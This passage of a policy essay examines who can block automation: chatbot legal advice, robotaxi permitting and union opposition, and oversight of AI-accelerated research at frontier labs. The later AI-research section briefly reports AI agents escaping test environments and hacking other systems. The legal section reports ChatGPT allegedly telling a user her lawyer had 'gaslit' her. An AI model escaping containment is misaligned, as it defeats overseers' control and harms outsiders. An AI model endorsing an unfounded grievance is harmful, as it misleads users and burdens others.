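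These dangers are good reasons to prefer a lawyer, but for people who cannot get one, the alternative to a chatbot is often no advice. The dangers are also a reason to let specialised services operate under conditions, such as checking every citation and carrying insurance. A bar association that closes such a service while tolerating general chatbots leaves the service's customers with less protection.

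Weitzman told Globes that lawyers already use AI tools themselves and that he had no objection to this for certain tasks. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильская коллегия адвокатов* (2026) reports that the Israeli bar's ethics committee ruled in September 2026 that lawyers may not give AI the authority to advise clients or conduct cases. Radiologists have drawn much the same line between assistive and autonomous AI.

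The rules appear to have shifted AI legal help more than they have reduced it. They stopped DoNotPay's courtroom experiment and threatened LoFrayer, while AI-written complaints went from almost none to nearly a fifth of those sampled. Nobody can count the services that never opened because of them. Markovich (2025), in *Scaling Justice*, argues that uncertainty about the rules deters developers, and that consumer protection and product liability laws already guard against harm. The FTC's case against DoNotPay only partly supports the second point, since it reached customers years after some had subscribed.

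### Liability for the makers of chatbots

Two efforts in 2026 could stop people from using general chatbots to get around the lawyers' monopoly. One is a lawsuit that the insurer Nippon Life filed against OpenAI in Chicago in March. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim in January 2024 and signed away her right to reopen it. When her lawyer told her so a year later, she allegedly gave his correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her. ChatGPT said that he had. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to produce 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements, according to the ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*. She then used it to start a second lawsuit.

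Nippon Life (2026) accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement contract and practising law without a licence. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law (The Law Reporters, *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*, 2026). It also argues that a system predicting words cannot have the knowledge or intent that some of the claims require. Nippon has countered that OpenAI, in its own account of a hacking incident, described its AI agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal. The case was still pending in October 2026.

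Kalish points out that Nippon relied on the older law for unlicensed individuals rather than the 1917 ban on corporate legal services, which seems to fit OpenAI best. He thinks a friend who had given Dela Torre the same help would plainly have broken the older law. Weitzman, writing about Israel, compared a chatbot to a neighbour to explain why it was harmless, but in Illinois the same comparison would favour Nippon.

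Dela Torre chose to rely on ChatGPT, but the injured party in this case is Nippon, which had to pay lawyers to answer what ChatGPT wrote. A warning that chatbots make mistakes might protect the user, but it would not help her opponent.

The other effort is a New York bill, S7263, which a state Senate committee approved 6–0 in early 2026, according to StateScoop. It would forbid a chatbot's "proprietor" to let it give a "substantive" response that, if a human gave it, would be unauthorised practice of law or another licensed profession. Users harmed by such a response could sue. A committee of the New York State Bar Association (2026) supports the bill, citing chatbots' growing ability to give the kind of detailed advice that professionals sell. Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) objects that the bill covers far more than chatbots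 that pretend to be lawyers, and leaves courts to guess how to distinguish information from advice.

Yolin (2026) explains in *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* that a proprietor is anyone who owns, operates or deploys the chatbot, but not a developer that only licenses the technology to others. OpenAI would therefore be liable for ChatGPT's advice to a tenant about an eviction. If a tenants' charity licensed the same model for its own website, the charity would be liable instead, with far less money to defend itself.

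## Robotaxis, drivers' unions and state legislatures

A robotaxi carries paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. The cars are much the same in every American state, but the permission they need differs, which makes the effect of veto points easier to see than usual. By June 2026 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, was operating in ten American cities, but not in New York. Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, attributes this to opposition from the mayor, the taxi lobby and labour unions.

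Drivers' unions need a governor, a legislature or a city council to block Waymo for them. They cannot stop it by striking, as dockworkers can stop a port, because its cars have no drivers.

### Permits in some states, a new law in others

The federal government sets safety standards for vehicles, while states and cities handle licensing, insurance and taxi services. Arizona asks a company to certify that its cars meet federal standards, obey traffic law and can stop safely if the system fails. To charge fares, the company also needs a ride-hailing permit. Texas barred its cities from regulating self-driving vehicles in 2017. A 2025 law added a requirement for state authorisation, which relies largely on the company's own statements, though officials can suspend a service that proves dangerous.

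California requires robotaxi companies to get permits from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether the cars may drive without a human, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry paying passengers. In August 2023 the commission let Waymo and Cruise charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, although city officials objected. Two months later, the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Unions and cities can argue before both agencies but can't vote on their decisions.

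Massachusetts and New York would have to change their laws before robotaxis could operate there. New York requires a driver to keep a hand on the steering wheel. Waymo's state policy director, Matt Walsh, told Massachusetts legislators that the company could not operate in any state without a law like the one it wanted from them, and that 25 states had such a law, according to the Worcester Business Journal.

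Because the legal defaults differ, unions would have to get a ban passed in Arizona but only have to block a bill in Massachusetts. They have often blocked bills elsewhere too. Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026) lists failed bills in Maryland, Minnesota, Missouri, Oregon, Virginia, Washington and Illinois, and reports that union leaders are defeating legislation in many states. Illinois was still considering a pilot programme in November, when *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls* (Shepherd, 2026) reported that Waymo was already mapping Chicago's streets.

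Unions sometimes ask for a study instead of a ban. In Minnesota, the Teamsters, who represent truck, delivery and transport drivers, and the AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, wanted a study of safety and jobs before the state authorised driverless cars, according to Axios' *Debate over driverless cars heats up at Minnesota's Capitol* (2026). The request is reasonable, but where driverless cars are banned by default, a late study keeps them off the road just as a veto would. In Washington, D.C., council members put off approving robotaxis until the city's transport department finished a report that had been due in autumn 2022. They were still waiting in February 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

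### The provision that Massachusetts dropped

Massachusetts legislators had two opposing bills before them in 2025. House Bill 3634 would have allowed driverless cars and stopped cities from banning them. The Teamsters supported the other, which would require a human operator in every autonomous vehicle (Revere Journal, *Mass. Teamsters push bill to require human control in driverless cars*, 2025).

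Boston's city councillors were also hostile to Waymo. They questioned the company for four hours in July 2025, according to Understanding AI's *Unions want to ban driverless taxis*. Several of them later proposed an ordinance that would keep driverless cars off the streets until the city had studied their effect on drivers' jobs, and would require a human safety operator in each car after that (Bloomberg Government, *Boston Weighs Curbs on Driverless Taxis in Threat to Waymo*, 2025).

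In 2026 Governor Maura Healey's administration planned another route, a provision in an economic development bill called the Mass Wins Act. The provision would have amounted to an operating permit for companies like Waymo, according to *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026). Legislators who wanted the bill's other measures would also have had a reason to accept this one.

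Healey's economic development secretary, Eric Paley, discussed the idea with union leaders in April and May. Bennett (2026), in *Maura Healey drops driverless-car plan after labor pushback*, says the leaders rejected it because it could eliminate union jobs and spread to trucking and public transport. The administration left the provision out, and neither legislative chamber added one. The public learned of this months later from a 30 November Boston Globe report, which Wilkins relies on.

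The App Drivers Union, which represents nearly 70,000 ride-hailing drivers, was one of the groups that met Paley. The state certified it in late May as the first union of its kind in the country. Certification lets it bargain with Uber and Lyft but gives it no rights over Waymo, so its influence on robotaxis was political. Healey was seeking re-election, and some unions had become less enthusiastic about her. At a rally celebrating the certification, a union member behind her held up a sign reading "Waymo Keep Out". According to MASSterList's *Healey scores union points*, she told reporters only that driverless cars raised real issues of public safety and weather.

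Wilkins credits the drivers with forcing the governor's decision. The order of events supports this, and Mark Fagan of the Harvard Kennedy School told the Globe that unions are "a pretty substantial voting bloc". But the administration did not give the unions' opposition as its reason. The provision might also have failed in the legislature, which had not passed the earlier bill. A June poll found that three-quarters of the state's voters opposed driverless vehicles, although MASSterList's *Speed bump for Waymo* notes that a coalition of unions paid for the poll.

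The unions' estimate of the threat is probably too high for the near future. In The Boston Globe's *Driverless car policy facing union, industry traffic jam* (2025), a Boston labour leader says driverless vehicles would displace about 70,000 app drivers and tens of thousands of Teamsters. Uber's *Unlocking the Promise of Autonomy* (2026) estimates that one robotaxi in California does the work of about four drivers, many of whom work part-time. At that rate, replacing 70,000 drivers in Massachusetts would take about 17,500 robotaxis. The first few hundred would more likely reduce drivers' earnings than put them out of work.

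Drivers' unions rallied against Waymo in Cambridge in October and warned of economic and safety risks (Petersen, *Drivers' unions rally against Waymo*, 2026). In November, a group led by former state transport secretary Jamey Tesler urged Healey to put the Department of Transportation in charge of oversight before driverless cars became widespread (Daily Hampshire Gazette, *Getting ahead of the driverless era in Massachusetts*, 2026). That would settle which agency supervises robotaxis, but companies would still need permission to run them.

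### New York and Washington

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, also withdrew a proposed change to the traffic law in February 2026, according to IT之家's *纽约叫停自动驾驶出租车扩张计划，Waymo 表示失望* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. The proposal failed even though it would have allowed robotaxi services only outside New York City.

Industry spending has not yet overcome the opposition. Uber and Waymo spent more than $15 million lobbying New York State officials in the first half of 2026 (Jefferson 2026, *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year Lobbying*). That total is a poor measure of spending on robotaxis, however, because an Uber-backed group that campaigned for insurance changes reported $12.7 million in lobbying. In September, Waymo backed a new advocacy group whose members include a former state commissioner of motor vehicles (Jefferson 2026, *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell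 Albany on Self-Driving Cars*).

Washington, D.C., came closer to a bargain with labour. After a ten-hour hearing in July, councillor Charles Allen revised a bill that would authorise robotaxis. The new version would give ride-hailing drivers the right to bargain collectively (Rogers, 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize*). It would also limit each company to 200 robotaxis and the whole city to 800. Raising these limits would require another law, which would give the council a second veto. The earlier version had let the transport department raise the limit itself.

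The bill would also weaken the transport department's veto by automatically granting a company its permit if the department missed the deadline for deciding on the application. Delay would then help Waymo rather than its opponents, who had benefited from the study being overdue.

Drivers would get little compensation for lost work. If each of the 800 robotaxis drove 50,000 miles a year, a charge of 7.5 cents a mile would raise $3 million, and permit fees of $750 per car would add $600,000. For the first three years, a quarter of the revenue left after the programme's running costs would go to retraining drivers, which would be at most $900,000 in the first year. By Uber's California estimate, 800 robotaxis could do the work of 3,200 drivers, so that would be less than $300 per driver. The right to organise might help them more, but a union of Uber drivers would be bargaining with a company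 that was losing rides to robotaxis.

Even this version stalled in committee within a week. *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee* (Collins, 2026) reports a failure in its headline but a delayed vote in its summary. Rogers thought paid service was unlikely before 2028 even if the council passed the bill in 2026, because funding, the mayor's signature, congressional review and local testing would still have to follow.

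### Uber and the 85 percent proposal

Uber spent its early years fighting regulators and unions, but in 2026 it began to support some of the same restrictions as the unions. It sold its self-driving division in 2020 and now works with more than 25 developers of autonomous vehicles. Waymo is both a partner and a rival. In Austin and Atlanta, passengers can book Waymo's cars only through Uber, as Ride AI's *Uber vs Waymo fight* explains, but elsewhere they can use Waymo's own app, and Uber earns nothing from those rides.

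Uber wants laws that require a "hybrid network", in which any company offering driverless rides must also offer rides with human drivers. In New Jersey, one of its lobbyists circulated wording that would require human drivers to provide 85 percent of rides on any such platform for three years. Aarian Marshall of Wired obtained the documents and first reported the proposal, according to Popa's *Uber lobbies to force robotaxis onto its app* (2026). In July 2026, eWeek's *Uber and Waymo Push Competing Visions for Federal Robotaxi Rules* reported that the wording was not in the pending bill and had not become law.

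The rule would affect Waymo and Uber very differently. For every 15 driverless rides, a company would have to provide at least 85 with human drivers. Waymo's own service has no human drivers, so it would have to recruit thousands of them or sell its rides through a company that already had them. Robotaxis make up less than 0.5 percent of Uber's trips worldwide, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union* (Sellers, 2026). If the share in New Jersey were similar, Uber could increase it about thirtyfold before reaching the 15 percent limit.

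Uber argues publicly that a gradual transition gives drivers time to adapt. It reports that drivers' hourly earnings and the share of their time spent carrying passengers fell in San Francisco and Los Angeles, where they compete with driverless fleets. It says earnings held steady in Austin, Atlanta and Phoenix, where drivers and robotaxis have shared its app. Uber has a commercial interest in the result, and its comparison does not separate the effect of a shared app from other differences between the cities, including the number of robotaxis in each.

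Uber also argues that human drivers can help older or disabled passengers and keep working when bad weather or a blackout stops robotaxis. These are real advantages, but a city could secure them without a particular quota by setting standards for accessibility and emergency service and letting each company decide how to meet them.

Manny Pastreich, president of the service workers' union 32BJ SEIU, told the Financial Times that pressure from the union and Uber had helped delay robotaxis, but that the union did not count on Uber's support lasting. Their aims coincide only for now, because Uber has put more than $10 billion into vehicles and stakes in self-driving companies and will want more robotaxis on its app once they are cheap enough. An outright ban would suit the unions better than Uber, while a quota that forced Waymo to work through Uber's app could satisfy Uber without saving many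 jobs in the long run.

Other rules can also favour one company over another. A New Jersey bill would require driverless cars to combine cameras with other kinds of sensors, which would exclude Tesla's camera-only robotaxis (Popa, 2026, *New Jersey's robotaxi bill could ban Tesla over lidar*). Extra sensors may make a car safer, so the effect on Tesla does not show why legislators wanted the rule.

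### Human operators and federal law

The Teamsters' main demand is a person in every vehicle. California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required human operators in heavy self-driving trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. He argued in 2023 that state regulators already had the power to keep such trucks safe. The legislature had passed the first bill by large majorities but did not override his veto.

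Cities have taken up the same idea. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles* that a proposed Minneapolis ordinance would require companies to pay a "safety monitor" at least the minimum wage to sit in each robotaxi. Diesel locomotives were still worth buying with a fireman aboard, but requiring a monitor would remove most of the reason to buy a robotaxi, whose main advantage over an ordinary taxi is that it needs no paid driver.

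A federal law could override these state and city rules. In 2017, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have limited states' control over the design and performance of self-driving cars, but the Senate never passed it. At a Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo and Tesla again asked for national rules. The committee's Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, argued that national rules would reduce conflicts between state requirements. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, supported legislation for self-driving vehicles but questioned whether states would keep enough power to respond to safety problems.

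Congress had not passed such a law by July. Waymo spent more than $1 million on federal lobbying between April and June, more than twice as much as a year earlier, according to Ars Technica's *Waymo doubles spending on lobbying in robotaxi battle with Uber* (2026). If a federal law covered only vehicle design, a state could still refuse to license a driverless taxi service.

Federal agencies can also make deployment easier without Congress. The Trump administration is rewriting safety standards written for cars with a steering wheel and pedals. The new standards would help companies such as Amazon's Zoox, which has built a vehicle without either, but they would not change New York's traffic law.

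### The safety evidence

Paley has said that the safety of driverless cars makes adopting them a "moral imperative." At a panel in February 2026, he compared them to an inoculation that could keep 80 percent of people out of the emergency room, and asked whether anyone would withhold it to protect emergency room workers' jobs. Agency Checklists (2026) reports that he was citing Waymo's data on fatal crashes. Paley was an early investor in Cruise and Uber, according to MASSterList.

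The most detailed published evidence on robotaxi safety comes from Waymo's own researchers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with estimated human crash rates in the same areas. They adjusted the human figures for the roads Waymo used and for minor crashes not reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92 percent fewer that injured pedestrians.

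Errors in the human benchmark are unlikely to explain differences this large entirely. But the study had no random assignment, so its results depend on how well the researchers matched robotaxi and human driving. Its four cities also have little snow, which makes the results weaker evidence about driving in a Boston winter.

The study covered too few miles to show that robotaxis prevent deaths. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, and more than 40,000 people die on US roads, or about 1.2 for every 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have caused about 0.7 deaths over the distance in the study. Even with twice the mileage, a company could have had no deaths by luck. The reduction in serious injuries makes fewer deaths likely, but Paley's claim about fatal crashes goes beyond this evidence.

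Unions reply that the technology is not ready. Chrissy Lynch, the president of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO, raised "serious safety, ethical, and workforce concerns" in Boston 25 News' *Lawmakers consider bills on self-driving cars while unions protest*. A robotaxi that blocks a fire engine may do harm that crash rates don't measure, and federal safety officials are trying to stop robotaxis from getting in the way of police and firefighters. Waymo also had to recall robotaxis in June 2026.

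A human operator could move a stranded car or help a passenger, but might not prevent many crashes, because people find it hard to stay alert when they almost never have to intervene. In 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety operator was watching a video. The unions would have a stronger safety case for trained staff who could reach a stopped car quickly, although that would preserve far fewer jobs.

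The unions openly object to robotaxis on grounds of both safety and employment, and better crash statistics could address only the first. Reason's *Driverless Cars* (2025) reported that Tom Mari, president of Teamsters Local 25, accused Waymo of wanting to make "trillions of dollars by eliminating jobs".

### How much of the market the law closes

Robotaxis have spread quickly where companies can get permission. Waymo provided more than 14 million rides in 2025. In China, where city governments decide which areas robotaxis may serve, Baidu reported 3.1 million fully driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025. Chinese drivers have no independent union to lobby against the service, although a taxi company in Wuhan complained in 2024 that robotaxis were taking its business. City officials there can still slow the spread if they worry about unemployment.

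The populations of the American places in dispute give a rough idea of how much of the market is closed.

| Where | Population in 2020 | Share of the United States |
|---|---|---|
| New York, Massachusetts and Washington, D.C. | 27.9 million | 8% |
| The seven states where Axios reports that bills failed | 51.4 million | 16% |
| New Jersey, where a bill is pending | 9.3 million | 3% |
| Everywhere else | 242.8 million | 73% |

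The law clearly bars paid driverless service in the places in the first row, and it may bar it in some or all of those in the next two. By this count, legal barriers affect between 8 and 27 percent of Americans. A failed bill does not always leave a ban in place, because the law in some states does not mention driverless cars. But some states in the last row also have no law authorising driverless cars, so the total could be higher.

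Population probably understates the commercial effect of a ban. New York, Boston, Chicago and Washington are dense cities where many people already pay for rides, so a robotaxi there could spend more of its day with a passenger than one in a small town. A ban in New York City therefore costs Waymo more than a rural ban covering the same number of people.

Technology and cost still limit robotaxis in more places than the law does. Uber says that about 8,000 of the American cities it serves will probably not suit robotaxis in the foreseeable future, though it has an interest in stressing the need for human drivers, and many of those cities may be too small to provide many rides. Most Americans live outside the states where the law is in dispute, yet Waymo was in only ten cities in June 2026. Companies still have to map each city, build depots and show that the cars can handle local weather.

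If every state had opened its roads in 2026, robotaxi rides would probably not have increased much that year, because Waymo could have supplied New York only by building more cars or diverting them from other cities. Legal barriers will matter more as fleets grow and companies run out of large cities that allow robotaxis.

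## AI research inside the laboratories and who can stop it

An AI company can use its own systems to build better ones without any permission comparable to the state approval Waymo needs before its cars can carry passengers without a driver. No licensing board reserves AI research for qualified people, no insurer decides whether to pay for it, and no union contract protects the researchers' tasks from automation. The work is legal unless somebody bans it, so opponents need a new law or a court order to stop it, and any veto player who sides with the companies can block the law.

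Outsiders control some of what the research needs, such as sites and electricity for data centres. Governments have also begun to intervene when companies release new models, although companies can run the AI research loop on unreleased models.

### How far the research loop has gone

AI systems now write most of the code at the leading AI companies, although four years earlier they could hardly produce one sensible line, according to *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon for mostly software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. That horizon was about an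 hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers.

Research also requires judgement, and models are weaker at that. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers improve models largely by rewarding successful attempts, which is easy when a computer can check the answer. Rewarding a good choice of research direction is much harder, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good.

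The best evidence on the loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had access to the company's internal data and interviewed staff. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR guessed AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. They now expect that in 2027 AI will become good enough that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones.

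Outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusions. Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. The public case relies mainly on an index of benchmark scores that includes unreleased models. Mowshowitz concedes that without the unreleased models, the scores could suggest one jump in capability followed by progress at the old rate.

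In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses the doubling in the pace of AI progress to estimate how much faster the researchers must be working. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The calculation treats capabilities as depending on the computing power used for training and on algorithmic improvements that get more out of it. If each normally contributes one unit of progress a year, then doubling the total from two units to four while computing power grows at its old rate requires algorithmic progress to triple, from one unit to three. Cotra allows for a speed-up of two to three times.

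Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that research labour *L* and experimental computing power *K* matter equally, which makes the rate of algorithmic progress proportional to √(*LK*). If *K* grows as before, doubling that rate takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten, as if each researcher had ten days for every day outside the company. Anthropic's staff informally put their speed-up at about twelve times.

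The estimate depends heavily on how well extra labour can substitute for computing power. If it substitutes poorly, AI would have to speed up researchers far more than tenfold to double overall progress. Such a large speedup would be hard to believe, which would suggest that METR had overestimated either the acceleration or AI's share of it.

Companies' own data also give reason to doubt that AI will soon do the whole job of AI research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published on how their staff use AI. For tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, the forecasts imply tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google observed. A benchmark result of 33 hours would correspond to about one hour of real work at OpenAI. AI can still speed up research if it does a great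 many short tasks.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company meets it when capabilities advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to progress, and AI is plausibly the cause. In the filing for its share sale, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. No outside body has the authority to settle the disagreement, because the policy is Anthropic's own.

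### Researchers and outside evaluators

AI companies compete for a small number of skilled researchers, who could refuse to work for a reckless employer. Anthropic chief Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Once a few recruits have done so, he writes, the other companies usually become more interested in those practices.

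AI researchers' influence depends on their employers needing them, so it is closer to a dockworker's than to a licensing board's. It will shrink as AI takes over more of the research. Many researchers also own shares in their companies, so unlike most dockworkers, they may gain from automating their own work. A union of AI researchers would have to win a say over automation soon, while a strike could still slow the work.

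Independent evaluators can assess a laboratory's risks but cannot veto its research. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February conclusion that the risk from automated research was low. Among other problems, Anthropic's argument drew on a small staff survey and neglected the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. METR could publish this criticism, but it could not make Anthropic stop or slow down.

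Amodei wants the law to require every frontier company to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun to do so voluntarily. These evaluators could warn a regulator about a dangerous project, but no American regulator has clear authority to act on the warning.

### Data centres and the building unions

AI companies cannot keep their data centres secret or move them easily once construction has begun. Each one needs land, a lot of electricity and usually the approval of a local council or planning board. Neighbours object to noise, water use and higher electricity bills, and local politicians depend on their votes. Data centre construction is the part of AI research whose politics most resemble those of robotaxis.

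Data Center Watch, which tracks this opposition, counted $18 billion of American projects that opponents had blocked and $46 billion that they had delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. It counted a further $98 billion of blocked or delayed projects from late March to June 2025. These totals are a poor measure of how much computing power the companies lost, because a developer that one county turns away can often build in another.

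Building unions generally support data centres because their members build them. Electricians, pipefitters and ironworkers can earn good wages on a large site for years. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its earlier trend, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). A finished data centre employs far fewer people, so these unions benefit most while companies keep starting new ones.

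Unions of drivers, office workers and others whose jobs AI might take have the opposite interest. Their members get little of the construction work, may pay more for electricity, and could later compete with the systems the data centre runs. This split makes it hard for organised labour to act as a single veto player. When the drivers' unions opposed robotaxis in Massachusetts, no comparable group of workers stood to gain from building the vehicles there, but the building trades will object if a governor blocks a data centre.

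Congress may make some of these projects harder to stop. In November 2026 the Senate was considering a bill that would reform power line planning and limit courts' power to review environmental decisions. Vladeck (2026), in *263. Congress Should Press Pause on BAAJA*, supports the planning reforms but objects that the bill reached the Senate floor without a hearing. The bill would also make it hard for later administrations to undo the current one's permits. Opponents would lose much of their ability to block projects by suing over permits, though a local council could still refuse to rezone the land.

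A shortage of data centres would slow research as well as sales. By Cotra's formula, the rate of algorithmic progress scales with the square root of the computing power available for experiments, so halving that power would cut the rate by about 29 percent. But a company short of computing power can move existing chips from customers to researchers without a planning board's approval. How long it could afford to do so depends partly on whether revenue from deployment pays for the research.

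### What governments can block

No American law requires a company to get approval before it trains a frontier model or uses one internally. California's SB 53 comes closest, because it requires large developers to summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but no official has to approve them.

Federal action in 2026 focused on model releases. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the order disclaims any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI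 initially limited the release of GPT-5.6.

Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. A company that has seen a competitor lose its best products for nearly three weeks has good reason to cooperate with a voluntary scheme. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that by early November the administration was refusing to release information about the scheme, so outsiders can't judge how well it protects the public.

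The early-access scheme does not cover internal use, so while officials test a model for 30 days, its developer can already use it to write code and run experiments for the next one. Export controls can apply inside a laboratory, because American rules treat giving certain controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export. This could disrupt a laboratory with many foreign researchers, but the rules were not written for judging whether a model is safe enough to help build its successor.

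The European Union has clearer powers over the market. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. The threat could influence internal decisions that the Commission has no direct authority over.

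The extent of that authority inside laboratories is disputed. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. In December 2026 Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If the Commission accepted that argument, the EU might have no veto over a test even if the model harmed outsiders during it.

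Amodei proposes a much stronger veto that would let the American government block both releases and internal training or use when the risk to the public is unacceptable, through a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary decisions. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) recounts with approval that Amodei would also let states pass stricter rules in most areas and keep companies liable for harm even when they comply with federal law.

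The proposal would take away some of Anthropic's freedom, but it would bind its competitors too, so the company may prefer it to stopping alone. The AI Futures Project supports it but expects disputes over individual decisions, because nobody yet has a reliable way to measure these risks. A regulator deciding on weak evidence could let a dangerous project continue or stop a safe one.

### A lawsuit to halt development

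On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Such an order would cover research inside the companies, which the American early-access scheme does not.

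The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders, who have warned that the technology could threaten humanity. The companies would find it difficult to argue in court that the danger is imaginary after telling investors and legislators that their products may be catastrophic.

A warning about future harm does not prove that a particular company is acting unlawfully now. California's unfair competition law also requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. In 2023 the state's supreme court allowed an organisation to meet this test by showing that it had diverted staff time to counter the practice, so the nonprofits may be able to meet it too. They would then have to persuade a judge to halt an industry that neither Congress nor the state legislature has chosen to halt, and even if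 they won completely, the ruling would not bind developers in China.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

For now, the companies themselves hold the most direct veto over the research loop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that companies should slow the improvement of AI so that work on its risks could keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of text.

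*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted time to improve the security of its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to align the next model better with its intended behaviour. No incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), but that pause does not prevent internal use.

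Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Modeling by the AI Futures Project suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Both can be right, because Amodei is describing what Anthropic gives up relative to its competitors, while the AI Futures Project is estimating when dangerous AI arrives.

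The forecasters' model simulates the research loop and estimates when AI will reach particular milestones. They estimate a policy's effect by comparing the dates with and without it. They report the median because the results vary widely with the assumptions.

The estimate of two to three days is small, about 5 to 7 percent of the 42-day delay, mainly because it assumes that only the pretraining run stops. Researchers keep looking for better algorithms with the help of existing models, and the run can use whatever they have discovered by the time it starts in January. They can also improve models that have already finished pretraining. If every advance had to wait for the new model, the delay would set progress back by the full 42 days. Lifland thinks the true effect is slightly larger than the estimate.

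The assumption that research continues fits Anthropic's announcement, but nobody outside the company can check how it is using the six weeks. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a public lie on this scale. The AI Futures Project favours a complete pause and considers Anthropic's measures too weak, but it estimates larger effects for other measures that Amodei supports.

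### Waiting periods and shared limits

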